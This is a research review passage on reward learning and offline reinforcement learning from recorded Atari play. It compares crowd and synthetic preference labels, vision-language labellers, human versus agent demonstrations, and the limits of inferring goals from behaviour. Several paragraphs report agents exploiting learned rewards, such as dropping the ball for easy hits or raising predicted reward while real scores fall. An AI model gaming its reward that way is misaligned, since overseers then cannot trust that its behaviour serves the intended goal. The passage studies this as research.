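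Covering the score is even more important here than in cloning, where visible digits can already mislead a policy, because a reward network can learn to copy the score from the screen instead of inferring the reward from play. Brown and colleagues also covered other displays, such as the number of enemies left in Beam Rider and the oxygen meter in Seaquest. Some traces of the score have to stay because they are part of the game, such as the missing bricks in Breakout. A tester can check whether the trained network relies on the digits by changing only them and seeing whether the inferred reward changes.

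**Retraining from the learned reward** shows whether it is good enough to act on. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) trains the same offline RL method on the true rewards and on zero rewards for comparison. The three scores give a simple measure:

share recovered = (learned − zero) / (true − zero)

If the policies score 90% with the learned reward, 60% with zero reward and 110% with the true reward, the share is (90 − 60) / (110 − 60), or 60%. For DQN Replay, the true reward in this formula should be the clipped one.

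**Deliberately wrong rewards** are necessary because offline RL can succeed without a good reward. In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) trained about 16,000 agents, mainly on simulated robot tasks. They replaced the true rewards with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true rewards with their signs reversed. On many datasets, the policies still performed well, and some beat those trained on the true rewards.

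Li and colleagues explain this by the caution built into many offline RL methods, which avoid actions that lead to situations outside the recording. If the recording contains only good play, staying within it is enough. A similar effect occurs if recordings of bad play end early, as when a robot falls over, because a cautious method then prefers the longer, better trajectories. They propose a measure of how much the data help:

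estimated bias = best return / (best return − lowest return with a wrong reward)

If the best return is 100 and the worst of the three controls scores 80, the measure is 5. If the worst control scores 20, the measure falls to 1.25, which means the reward matters much more.

*Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) also finds that many standard robot datasets are unsuitable for testing learned rewards, because zero or constant rewards do surprisingly well. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) screens datasets with the same three wrong rewards as Li and colleagues before testing its method. *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) finds that when only some of the data has rewards, filling in zeros for the rest often works well without a reward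 model.

Nobody seems to have published the Survival Instinct experiment on Atari. Li and colleagues' results suggest that data taken only from late in training would be a poor test, because a cautious method could do well on it with any reward. Full replay data should be better, because on robot datasets with varied behavior from several stages of training, policies trained with wrong rewards generally did worse than those trained with the true ones.

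Random rewards between 0 and 1 are a flawed control on Atari because they average 0.5 per step and so reward survival, which is already a good strategy in many games. Shuffling the inferred rewards among the recorded steps is a fairer control, since it keeps their average and spread but removes their connection to the play. Adding a control with a constant positive reward would show how much of the result comes from staying alive.

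The choice of offline RL method also affects the comparison. With zero rewards, ordinary Q-learning has no basis for ranking actions, so its policy may be close to random and almost any learned reward will look useful. BCQ would still choose plausible recorded actions and would probably score about as well as cloning. On RL Unplugged, BCQ's median with the real rewards is about 54 points above cloning's, so a learned reward could improve on zero rewards by up to roughly that much.

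## Having people judge the recorded play

Recordings of a DQN agent contain no human play, but people can still judge them. Usually an annotator watches two short clips and picks the better one. A reward network learns from many such choices with the Bradley-Terry loss, as in T-REX. An offline RL method then trains a policy on the recordings using the learned rewards.

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer the aim of the DQN agent from its recorded play. When people judge clips of that play, the learned reward should reflect the annotators' preferences instead.

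### How Uni-RLHF collected its labels

Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) applied this design to Atari in *Uni-RLHF*, which introduces a labelling platform and a public collection of labels for 30 tasks. They paid about 100 people, aged 18 to 45 and from various professions, with no experience in reinforcement learning or robotics. The annotators compared 2,000 pairs of clips for each of five Atari games and could call the two clips in a pair equal.

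The clips come from D4RL-Atari's "medium" slice, recorded between nine and ten million steps into training. Yuan and colleagues avoided the "expert" slice because an agent can do well there through good imitation, without learning a reward. Each clip shows 40 recorded steps in two seconds, about a third faster than the game runs.

Annotators read a description of the task and studied five pairs that the researchers had already judged and explained. For Atari, the researchers also asked them to play the game for at least ten minutes. The researchers checked some of the labels against their own and discarded those below an accuracy threshold. In a trial on cars turning left in a driving simulator, these measures raised agreement with the researchers to 98%, but that figure may not apply to Atari.

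The researchers also told annotators what counted as better play. The instructions for Breakout, Enduro and Q\*bert include the sentence "scoring more should be considered a better choice". In Pong, the better clip was the one with more points won and fewer lost, and in Boxing it was the one with more punches landed and fewer taken. An annotator who preferred long rallies because they were fun to watch would have broken the instructions, and the accuracy filter might have removed their labels.

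Such guidance can change people's choices. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), people who had learned a rule for comparing clips made choices that fitted it better.

### Crowd labels against synthetic labels

Yuan and colleagues trained CQL with the same settings on the true reward, a reward learned from the crowd's choices, and a reward learned from synthetic labels, which a script produces by comparing the true rewards in the two clips. The table gives average game scores over three training runs, with standard deviations. The last column gives a 95% confidence interval, calculated from these figures, for the crowd-label score minus the synthetic-label score.

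| Game | True score | Synthetic labels | Crowd labels | Crowd's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 78.2 ± 7.8 | 62.4 ± 7.8 | 64.5 ± 10.6 | −20 to 24 |
| Breakout | 79.9 ± 42.0 | 3.0 ± 1.0 | 33.5 ± 10.8 | 4 to 57 |
| Enduro | 196.9 ± 4.9 | 189.5 ± 8.3 | 191.5 ± 8.3 | −17 to 21 |
| Pong | 14.5 ± 2.6 | 18.5 ± 2.2 | 18.6 ± 2.1 | −5 to 5 |
| Q\*bert | 11,013 ± 1,656 | 8,171 ± 2,388 | 11,302 ± 313 | −2,700 to 8,900 |

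Crowd labels did better than synthetic ones in all five games. Yuan and colleagues suggest that people notice details of play that a simple reward function does not capture. But Breakout is the only game where the lead is clearly larger than random variation in training could produce. The five wins together are also weak evidence, because if the two kinds of label were equally good, one or the other would still win every game about 6% of the time.

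Crowd labels had no general advantage over synthetic labels on the study's 24 simulated robot datasets either. With CQL and the simplest reward network, crowd labels averaged higher on mazes (37.1 versus 29.3) but lower on walking and running (50.1 versus 50.9) and on robot-hand tasks (40.2 versus 42.4).

The Atari comparison also lacks a control with deliberately wrong rewards. In Enduro, all three kinds of reward led to scores within 4% of each other. CQL is partly an imitation method, so it might have come close to these scores without any reward.

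The suggestion about details has a more basic problem. The researchers graded every policy by the game's own score, so a preference for something outside the score could help only if it also brought in points. If crowd labels lead to a higher score, people have guided the policy towards points better than the script did, possibly without wanting anything other than points.

### Why people might do better in Breakout

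Breakout's large gap may have to do with the length of the clips. Suppose 60% of two-second Breakout clips contain no points. Then 36% of random pairs have no points on either side, and a script that looks only at points has to call them equal. Each tie adds the loss

L = −½ log P − ½ log(1 − P),

where P is the network's probability that the first clip is better. The loss is lowest at P = 0.5, so training pushes the total rewards of the two clips together. If the ball gets past the paddle in one clip and is safely on its way up in the other, the network learns to value them equally. A person would probably prefer the second.

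Ties can't be the whole explanation, because they should be common in Pong too. A late-training Pong episode lasts about 2,070 decisions. If it has around 25 points, one is scored about every 80 decisions, and about half of all 40-step clips contain none. Yet synthetic labels worked as well as crowd labels in Pong. The games may differ because a miss in Pong loses a point, which the script detects, while a miss in Breakout loses a life but no points.

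If so, people supplied information that the score of a short clip leaves out but the score of a whole game reflects, because losing a ball means breaking fewer bricks later. Researchers could test this by adding a penalty for lost balls to the script, or by using longer clips.

### Earlier experiments with live agents

Two earlier studies compared human and synthetic labels while the agent was still playing, so people judged new clips as its behaviour changed. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used seven Atari games and 5,500 human choices per game. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, used nine games and up to 6,800 choices, and gave the agent human demonstrations to start from. Both studies hid the on-screen score and used 1.7-second clips. At 750 choices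 an hour, the rate Ibarz and colleagues assume, labelling 2,000 pairs would take less than three hours.

In most games, human labels did about as well as synthetic ones or slightly worse. Christiano and colleagues found that human labels worked better in Enduro, where people rewarded any progress towards overtaking. In Q\*bert, the agent trained on human labels never learned to beat the first level, possibly because short clips of the game are confusing. Uni-RLHF's crowdsourced annotators had no such trouble with Q\*bert. Their clips were longer and came from an agent that had already trained for nine million steps, which may have made the clips easier to judge.

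Ibarz and colleagues report that human labels were clearly worse than synthetic ones in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge, and better only in Beam Rider. In Breakout and Pong, the annotators cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes benefited from dropping the ball to get an easy hit after the restart.

An offline policy has less opportunity to exploit such a reward. CQL stays fairly close to the recorded moves, which came from a DQN agent that was playing for points and had little reason to drop the ball on purpose. So a reward for hitting the ball could harm a live agent and still help an offline one. This is only a guess, and the earlier studies had just one human-labelled run in each setting.

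The synthetic labels in both studies may also have suited Breakout better, because the script that produced them penalised the end of a game, except in Pong. Without demonstrations, agents trained on these labels scored from about 20 to 100 points in Breakout, depending on the method and the number of labels. Uni-RLHF's score of 3.0 with synthetic labels is much lower, even allowing for the lack of live play. The crowd labels' large lead may therefore be due as much to a poor synthetic baseline as to good human judgement.

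People also make mistakes. Ibarz and colleagues observed error rates of 5–10%, which mattered little in most games but did serious harm in Montezuma's Revenge. Both studies allow for errors by replacing P in the loss with

0.9·P + 0.05,

as if annotators answered at random one time in ten. A wrong label then adds a loss of at most −log 0.05 ≈ 3.0, however confident the network is, so a few slips cannot dominate the training.

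Live labelling lets people correct the reward when the agent starts to exploit it, which a fixed recording doesn't allow. Ibarz and colleagues froze some finished reward networks and trained new agents on them. In H.E.R.O., Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the agents found ways to collect more predicted reward while their real scores fell. Christiano and colleagues had a similar problem in Pong when they collected labels only at the start of training. Some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, and played extremely long rallies. Labels for DQN Replay are just as fixed, so the learned reward is probably safer to use with a cautious offline method than with an agent that can explore.

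### Labels from vision-language models

Vision-language models, which take images as well as text, could replace the annotators. Nobody seems to have published such labels for DQN Replay clips, but *VLM-AR3L* (2026) tested several models on other tasks, including robot and Minecraft tasks, with 100 pairs of images per task. The most reliable model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, chose the better image more than 70% of the time on every task, compared with 50% for guessing. An error rate approaching 30% would still be several times the human rate in Ibarz and colleagues' experiments. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026), which also uses models as annotators, notes that a loss based on the absolute error is less affected by noisy labels than the usual loss.

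Schmid and Frosio (2026), in *VLMs for Videogame Data Annotation*, had models answer questions about five-frame sequences from Trackmania, a racing game, and compared the answers with a person's. Their main measure was

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall),

where precision is the share of reported events that really happened and recall is the share of real events that the model reported. When the question was whether the car was hitting a barrier, ChatGPT-5.4 reached an F1 of 70% with images at a resolution of 512, but only 31% at 128. Images in DQN Replay are 84 pixels wide, although Atari graphics are much simpler. Telling the model which keys the player was pressing raised the result at the higher resolution to 77%. Researchers could try the same with the actions recorded in DQN Replay.

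In *AtariBench*, Fu, Huo and colleagues (2026) had models including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 play 20 Atari games, and found that they often misjudged objects' motion and direction. Playing is harder than judging a clip, but a model that can't tell whether the ball is going up or down will struggle to label Breakout. Newer models may do better. A direct test would be to give a model Uni-RLHF's Atari pairs and measure how often it agrees with the crowdsourced labels.

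Even accurate labels from a model would be indirect evidence about people. A model trained on text about Breakout may label play by the rule that the aim is to break bricks, without any information about what a particular person would enjoy or object to.

### What clip choices can show about intent

At most, this design can show that people agree on which of two recorded clips is better. The trained policies' scores are a poor measure of that agreement. *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues, 2024) found that human and synthetic labels can lead to similarly good policies without agreeing strongly with each other. It is better to have several people judge the same pairs and to report how often they agree with one another and with the score.

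The most informative pairs are those in which most people reject the higher-scoring clip. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) describes such cases in a robotics study with five volunteers. The volunteers could see each clip's total reward, but in some comparisons most of them chose the lower-scoring clip because the robot in the other clip looked clumsy. Similar cases in Atari would support Yuan and colleagues' suggestion much better than game scores do. Pooling everyone's labels could hide these cases, though. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* reports weak results with some of Uni-RLHF's robot labels and suggests that the annotators may have had different preferences.

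People can also only choose between clips of what the DQN agent did. Christiano and colleagues used about 1,300 of their own choices to teach a live agent to stay level with the other cars in Enduro instead of overtaking them. As the agent learned, it produced more of the driving they wanted. A recorded DQN agent was rewarded for overtaking, so its clips probably contain little steady driving alongside other cars. Annotators who wanted that driving could still pick the better clip of each pair, but an offline policy would have few good examples to learn from.

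Enduro would be a good test of how well a trained policy reflects what the annotators wanted. One group of annotators could judge the recorded clips by how well the car overtakes other cars, and another by how well it stays level with them. The researchers would train a policy on each set of labels, then ask new people who don't know which is which to match the policies to the aims. Yuan and colleagues did something similar with a simulated walking robot, and all five judges correctly picked out the video meant to look most human.

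## What changes when the player is a person

A person playing Atari sees the same screen as a DQN agent and has the same 18 actions. But people react late, stop to think, remember earlier parts of the game and sometimes want things other than points. Each of these can break a method that works on DQN recordings.

### How human play differs

*Atari-HEAD* (Zhang, Walshe and colleagues, 2019), a collection of human Atari recordings, puts the delay between seeing and acting at 250 to 300 milliseconds. In one of its Breakout examples, the player moved the paddle left 287 milliseconds, or 17 frames, after the screen that called for it. A cloning program trained on such a recording learns to go left on the wrong screen. Giving it four images, as DQN had, does not solve this, because at 15 decisions a second the oldest image is only 200 milliseconds old, too recent to show the screen the player reacted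 to.

A simple remedy is to shift the recorded actions back in time before training. *Benchmarking End-to-End Behavioural Cloning on Video Games* (Kanervisto, Pussinen and Hautamäki, 2020) tested this on human recordings and found the largest improvement with a shift of five frames, or 83 milliseconds. This is much shorter than a full reaction time, perhaps because players often anticipate events and press the button early.

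Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) point out in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* that people also pause before acting. Suppose a Breakout player looks at the screen for 19 frames and launches the ball on the 20th. The 20 screens are nearly identical, so a good clone gives waiting a probability of 0.95 and launching 0.05. A clone that samples its actions launches the ball after about 20 frames, but one that always takes the most probable action never launches it. Gulcehre and colleagues used the most probable action for their clones of DQN agents, whereas Kanervisto and colleagues found that sampling worked better for clones of people.

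Because people plan ahead, their moves depend less on the current screen alone. Zhang and colleagues noticed that players often held a key down until they reached a subgoal, then released it and planned the next sequence. In Frostbite, one player took 217 milliseconds to decide in a simple situation and 1,158 in a complicated one. A learner may need information about earlier events to predict such play.

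Some people can be harder to copy than others, even when they play equally well. Kanervisto and colleagues recorded three people playing a scenario in the shooter Doom, and all three got the highest possible score in every game. Clones trained on one player's games averaged between 4 and 11 points, depending on the player. Mixing players with different styles in the training data can also cause problems. If half of the players pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a clone that chooses a direction afresh at every step may turn back and forth in front of it.

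Human mistakes also follow patterns. In Freeway, where the player steers a chicken across a road, Zhang and colleagues show a player watching one car and getting hit by another. More data averages out DQN's random moves, but not a mistake that people make regularly in the same situation. A clone will copy that mistake, and a reward learner that assumes competent play may infer that the player wanted to be hit. DQN makes regular mistakes too, but researchers know what reward it was trained to maximize.

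People may not always play for the highest score, and a player who wants a pleasant challenge may choose different moves from one who does. In *Atari Games Challenge* (2026), 19 people played three games at three levels of difficulty and reported after each session how they had experienced it. The study also recorded their eye movements and brain activity.

Finally, there is far less data from human play. Atari-HEAD has 7.9 million frames across 20 games. At DQN's rate of one decision every four frames, this is about 100,000 decisions per game, or one five-hundredth of a DQN Replay run. That is still similar in size to the late-training slices in the OREO experiments, so researchers have enough human data to repeat cloning experiments, but not experiments that need full replay data.

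The shortage is specific to Atari. *NitroGen* (2026) collects 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games and reconstructs the players' inputs from the images. *GameHorizon Suite* (2026) has 5,000 hours from 100 experienced players, with their keyboard and mouse actions recorded directly.

### The same task with different demonstrators

*What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues, 2021) compared agent and human data on two simulated tasks, lifting a cube and moving a can into a bin. One dataset came from a reinforcement learning agent, another from an experienced person controlling the robot remotely, and a third from six people of varying skill. The table shows how often the trained policies succeeded at the can task.

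| Method | Agent | One person | Six people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 64.7% | 95.3% | 86.0% |
| Cloning with memory | 68.7% | 100% | 100% |
| BCQ | 75.3% | 88.7% | 62.7% |
| CQL | 1.3% | 38.0% | 22.0% |

BCQ beat ordinary cloning by about 11 points on the agent's data, but lost to it by 7 points on one person's data and by 23 on the data from six people. Someone who tested only on agent data would therefore choose the worse method for human data. CQL did badly with every source, so its failure on this task has little to do with whether the data came from people.

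The agent's data was also larger and contained more bad play, because it came from many stages of training, with 300 attempts from each. Such data suits offline RL better than cloning. To see whether BCQ could use human failures, Mandlekar and colleagues had one person record a success and a deliberate failure from each of 100 starting positions. BCQ still did worse than cloning, at 44.7% against 64.0%. This suggests that the mixture of good and bad play does not fully explain BCQ's success on the agent's data, although 200 attempts may be too few for BCQ.

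Adding memory to the cloned network raised its success rate by 4 percentage points with the agent's data, 5 with one person's data and 14 with data from six people. The gain may have been largest with six people because a network with memory can follow a single style for longer. But the clone of one person already succeeded 95% of the time without memory, so it had little room to improve. On a harder task, in which two robot arms hand over a hammer, memory raised the success rate from 17% to 71% with data from one person.

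Orsini and colleagues compared demonstrators for adversarial imitation, the family of methods that includes GAIL. If D is the discriminator's estimate of the probability that a step came from the demonstrator, the two main rewards for the learner are

GAIL: r = −ln(1 − D)

AIRL: r = ln D − ln(1 − D)

The researchers had demonstrations from both an agent and a person for two tasks with a simulated hand, opening a door and hammering a nail. The AIRL reward worked best with the agent's demonstrations, and the GAIL reward worked best with the person's.

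When D is 0.99, both rewards are about 4.6. When D is 0.01, GAIL's reward is 0.01 and AIRL's is −4.6, so AIRL heavily punishes steps the demonstrator would hardly ever take. This suits a learner that can match the demonstrator closely. But the people in these recordings could stop when they considered the task done, while the learner had to continue for 200 steps and could not avoid situations missing from the demonstrations. Orsini and colleagues suspect this is why GAIL's milder penalty helped.

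Showing the discriminator the actions as well as the situations improved results for most tasks with agent demonstrations but worsened them with human ones. Human demonstrations also required more protection against memorising details. After training more than 500,000 agents, Orsini and colleagues concluded that "artificial demonstrations are not a good proxy for human data". They caution that their human data covered only two tasks. Some of the difference came from letting people decide when to stop, which matters less in Atari, where the game normally ends the episode.

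Human demonstrations are harder to learn from in some tests but not in others. In *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (2025), the standard methods appeared unable to learn from human recordings of Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft. But *ExpertGen* (2026) found that robot policies trained on six human demonstrations, expanded by software to 1,000, did much better than those trained on demonstrations from hand-written programs. *DiscoDemo* (2026) reports that agents produce short, efficient movements, while expanded human demonstrations tend to preserve the person's detours.

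None of these studies used Atari, so applying their findings to DQN Replay is an inference. Robot arms take continuous actions, while an Atari player chooses one of 18. The inference is most convincing for problems both settings share, such as memory and mixed styles. It is weaker for the choice between the GAIL and AIRL rewards, because that choice may have depended on when people stopped.

### Human Atari recordings

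*The Atari Grand Challenge Dataset* (Kurin, Nowozin and colleagues, 2017) contains 45 hours of people playing in a web browser. Its 2,367 episodes cover five games: Space Invaders, Q\*bert, Ms. Pac-Man, Video Pinball and Montezuma's Revenge. The players ranged from beginners to experts, with Ms. Pac-Man scores between 10 and 29,311. Pong and Breakout are missing because the researchers could not exactly replay the signals from a paddle controller.

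Atari-HEAD has 117 hours of play from four amateurs who knew the games. The game paused at every frame until the player pressed a key, and ran at 20 frames a second, a third of the normal speed, while the player held a key down. This removed much of the reaction delay and helped the players score very well. They averaged 440 points in Breakout, compared with 32 for the human reference in the 2015 paper on DQN. But the pauses and slower speed also make Atari-HEAD a poor record of how people play at normal speed.

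Kanervisto and colleagues used behavioural cloning to train policies on both datasets, with a larger release of the Grand Challenge data containing 4,284 episodes. The table shows the best result for each game across different selections of episodes and time shifts. The human reference is the average score of the best 5% of Grand Challenge episodes. The last column is calculated from the scores.

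| Game | Random play | Best clone | Human reference | Human-normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q\*bert | 163 | 9,692 | 23,464 | 41% |
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 1,812 | 4,740 | 38% |
| Space Invaders | 159 | 565 | 1,776 | 25% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 173 | 812 | 12,903 | 5% |
| Video Pinball | 22,622 | 21,715 | 34,880 | −7% |

The clones did much worse than good human players in every game. In Q\*bert, a clone trained on all the episodes barely beat random play, while one trained on the best 5% reached more than 20% of the human reference even without a time shift. Human data has an advantage in Montezuma's Revenge. DQN scores zero there, but people know what a key and a door are for, so even a mediocre copy of their play collects some points.

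A clone's low score does not by itself show that people are hard to imitate. Zhang and colleagues' clone averaged 1.3 points in Breakout. It predicted the player's action correctly 80.7% of the time, compared with 80.0% for always guessing the most common action. When they added a prediction of where the player was looking, accuracy rose to only 81.6%, but the score rose to 16.1. The OREO study's clones of DQN also did badly in Breakout and, like Zhang and colleagues' clone, saw only a single image, so the human demonstrator may not have been the main problem.

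Banayeeanzade and colleagues also got poor results from cloning the players in Atari-HEAD and suspected that those players were not good enough. For their own 19 hours of recordings, they discarded episodes that did not beat the best reinforcement learning policies. Filtering by score improves the demonstrations, but it also removes many of the mistakes that a test on human play should include.

### Offline learning from StarCraft players

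*AlphaStar Unplugged* has enough human data for a proper test of offline RL. Its 1.4 million StarCraft II games come from the top 22% of players in the online rankings and contain more than 30 years of play. To handle human timing, the paper treats delay as part of the action, so the network predicts both what the player does and how long the player waits before acting again. The network also receives each player's skill rating during training, and the highest rating when it plays.

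Four methods that had clearly beaten cloning on RL Unplugged's Atari data did badly. Offline Q-learning won none of its games against a strong built-in opponent. BCQ and CRR won 83–84%, about the same as cloning. Full MuZero Unplugged training also failed, because the policy soon settled on a few actions with overestimated values.

The offline RL methods that succeeded on StarCraft were more conservative. They estimated how likely the recorded players were to win from each position, then used this estimate to improve on a cloned policy. The actor-critic version, which trains a policy using a separate value estimate, played worse when the researchers updated the estimate as the policy changed. With the estimate fixed, the best methods won 95–98% of games against the built-in opponent, compared with 88% for cloning. Cloning also reached 95% after extra training on games won by the highest-rated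 players, but remained somewhat weaker against other opponents.

The different ranking of methods may be due to the game rather than the human players. StarCraft has about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step, so most of them never appear in the data, whoever is playing. It also hides much of the opponent's activity and gives a reward only at the end. That reward is a poor guide to skill, because a weak player who beats another weak player gets a higher reward than a professional who loses to another professional.

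Memory helped less reliably than it had in the robot experiments. One kind of memory network predicted human actions better than a network without memory but won only 70% of its games, compared with 84%. Another kind won 89%, but only after twice as much training.

### Goals and biases

Better methods or more data may eventually solve the problems of delay, memory and mixed styles. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a problem that more recordings cannot solve. They represent a person by a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns the reward into a policy, including all the person's biases and limitations:

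π = p(R)

An observer sees only the policy π and has to work out both p and R. This leaves more ambiguity than usual in inverse reinforcement learning, where the observer assumes that the player is good at getting the reward.

Consider a Pong player who returns most balls but misses some. At least four explanations fit:

| Reward | Planner | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Points for beating the opponent | Tries to get the reward, but reacts slowly | The player wants to win and makes mistakes |
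| Points for losing to the opponent | Treats every reward as its opposite | The player wants to lose and is extremely bad at it |
| 1 for each move the player makes, 0 for any other | Takes the move with the highest immediate reward | The player wanted every move, including the misses |
| 0 for everything | Makes the same moves whatever the reward | The player has no aims |

All four predict the same move on every screen, so watching more Pong does not help distinguish them. Watching other games does not help either, because Armstrong and Mindermann's argument assumes that the observer knows what the player would do in every situation. Every possible reward fits the behaviour if the observer is free to assume any planner.

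The second explanation comes from reversing both halves of the first. Define a planner −p by (−p)(R) = p(−R). Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π.

Preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out the wrong answers. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward and the planner. Every candidate explanation has to produce π, so none can be much shorter than a description of π itself. The third and fourth explanations add only a few lines to that description, so they are among the simplest possible. The second is about as long as the first because it only adds two minus signs.

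Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the true explanation is probably longer than the third and fourth, because it has to describe each human bias in detail. But program length depends on the programming language, and the true explanation could be the shortest in a sufficiently strange one.

People often agree when they judge one another's aims. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions that do not come from observation alone, such as that someone playing Pong usually wants to win. They therefore see "no reason for despair". A reward learner can use similar assumptions, but an explanation that fits the player's behaviour does not show that those assumptions are correct.

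This problem mostly doesn't arise with a DQN agent, because researchers already know its reward and planner and don't have to infer them from its play. The reward is the clipped, discounted score, and the planner is a published learning algorithm. Researchers can also test a different proposed reward by training new DQN agents on it and checking whether they play like the recorded one, which they can't do with a person.

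However, all four explanations also fit a DQN agent's moves, so a reward learner cannot identify the right one from the recordings alone. It can do so only because its designers assumed that the player was reasonably competent, which is true of late DQN play in Pong. Success on DQN data therefore shows that a method can infer a reward when its assumption about the player is correct, but not that the same assumption is correct for people.

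### The case for agent data

The main argument for using agent data is that the agent's objective is known, whereas people may be unable to say exactly what they wanted. If a reward learner fails to recover the objective of a DQN agent that plays Pong almost perfectly, there is little reason to trust what it infers about a person whose aims nobody can check.

Another advantage of DQN Replay is its scale, about 278,000 hours of play at normal speed. Researchers can also repeat the recording with one change, such as a different reward or more random moves, and see whether the inferred reward changes as it should. They can't do the same with a person, who would still remember the game when learning it again with a different aim.

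Agents also need no rest, payment or privacy protection. Zhang and colleagues needed approval from an ethics board, and their players had to rest for at least 15 minutes after each 15-minute session. For *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), people played altered Atari games for 45 to 50 minutes. The researchers promised in the consent form to delete the data of anyone who withdrew, and all participants' data after ten years. These protections are sensible, but they would make a permanent public benchmark difficult to maintain.

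### A paired test

Training the same methods on matched recordings of people and DQN agents would directly test how far results on DQN data apply to people. *Deriving Decision-Relevant Visual Features from Human Gameplay for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) has already matched such recordings in six games, to compare what people and agents pay attention to. It used every fourth frame of Atari-HEAD and cut recordings of DQN-type agents to the same length.

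A test of imitation should also match the human and DQN data in skill and variety. For each of the four people in Atari-HEAD, the tester could train a separate DQN agent, freeze it when its average score is close to that person's, and record the same number of steps. New recordings are better than slices of DQN Replay because the tester can switch off sticky actions, which Atari-HEAD does not use. The tester should leave out games where DQN never becomes as good as the people. All policies then play in the same test environment, and the tester compares each one with its own demonstrator.

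If the results differ, the tester can look for the cause in further runs, either by shifting the human actions back a few frames or by delaying the agent. In *Physical Atari* (2026), an agent plays through a camera and a mechanically operated joystick, with a delay of about 165 milliseconds, though adding a delay in software would be simpler. To test memory, the tester could add earlier screens to the learner's input, as *Estimating Central, Peripheral, and Temporal Visual Contributions to Human Decision Making* (2026) does with four past states spaced 15 frames apart.

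A test of reward learning needs players whose aims are at least roughly known. In Enduro, the tester could ask one group of people to overtake as many cars as possible and another to stay level with the other cars, then train agents on rewards that match those two aims. The reward learner would have to infer the aim from the play alone. People may not follow the instructions perfectly, so the tester should also ask them afterwards what they were trying to do.

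| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Methods rank in the same order, and perform about equally well, on both sources | Results on DQN data are a reasonable guide to human play in these games |
| A method works on agents but fails on people until the tester corrects for delay or adds memory | The method needs better handling of human timing or memory, and its earlier results may otherwise carry over |
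| A method works on agents and still fails on people after these corrections | Mixed styles, regular mistakes or different aims are likely causes, and success on DQN data is a poor guide for this method |
| A method fails on both | The amount of data or the input may be at fault, which the tester can check by recording more agent play |
| A method works on people but fails on agents | Something specific to DQN play, such as frequent switching between equally good moves, makes the method look worse than it is |
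| A reward learner identifies the agents' aims but not the people's | Its assumptions about how players pursue their aims fit DQN agents but probably not people |
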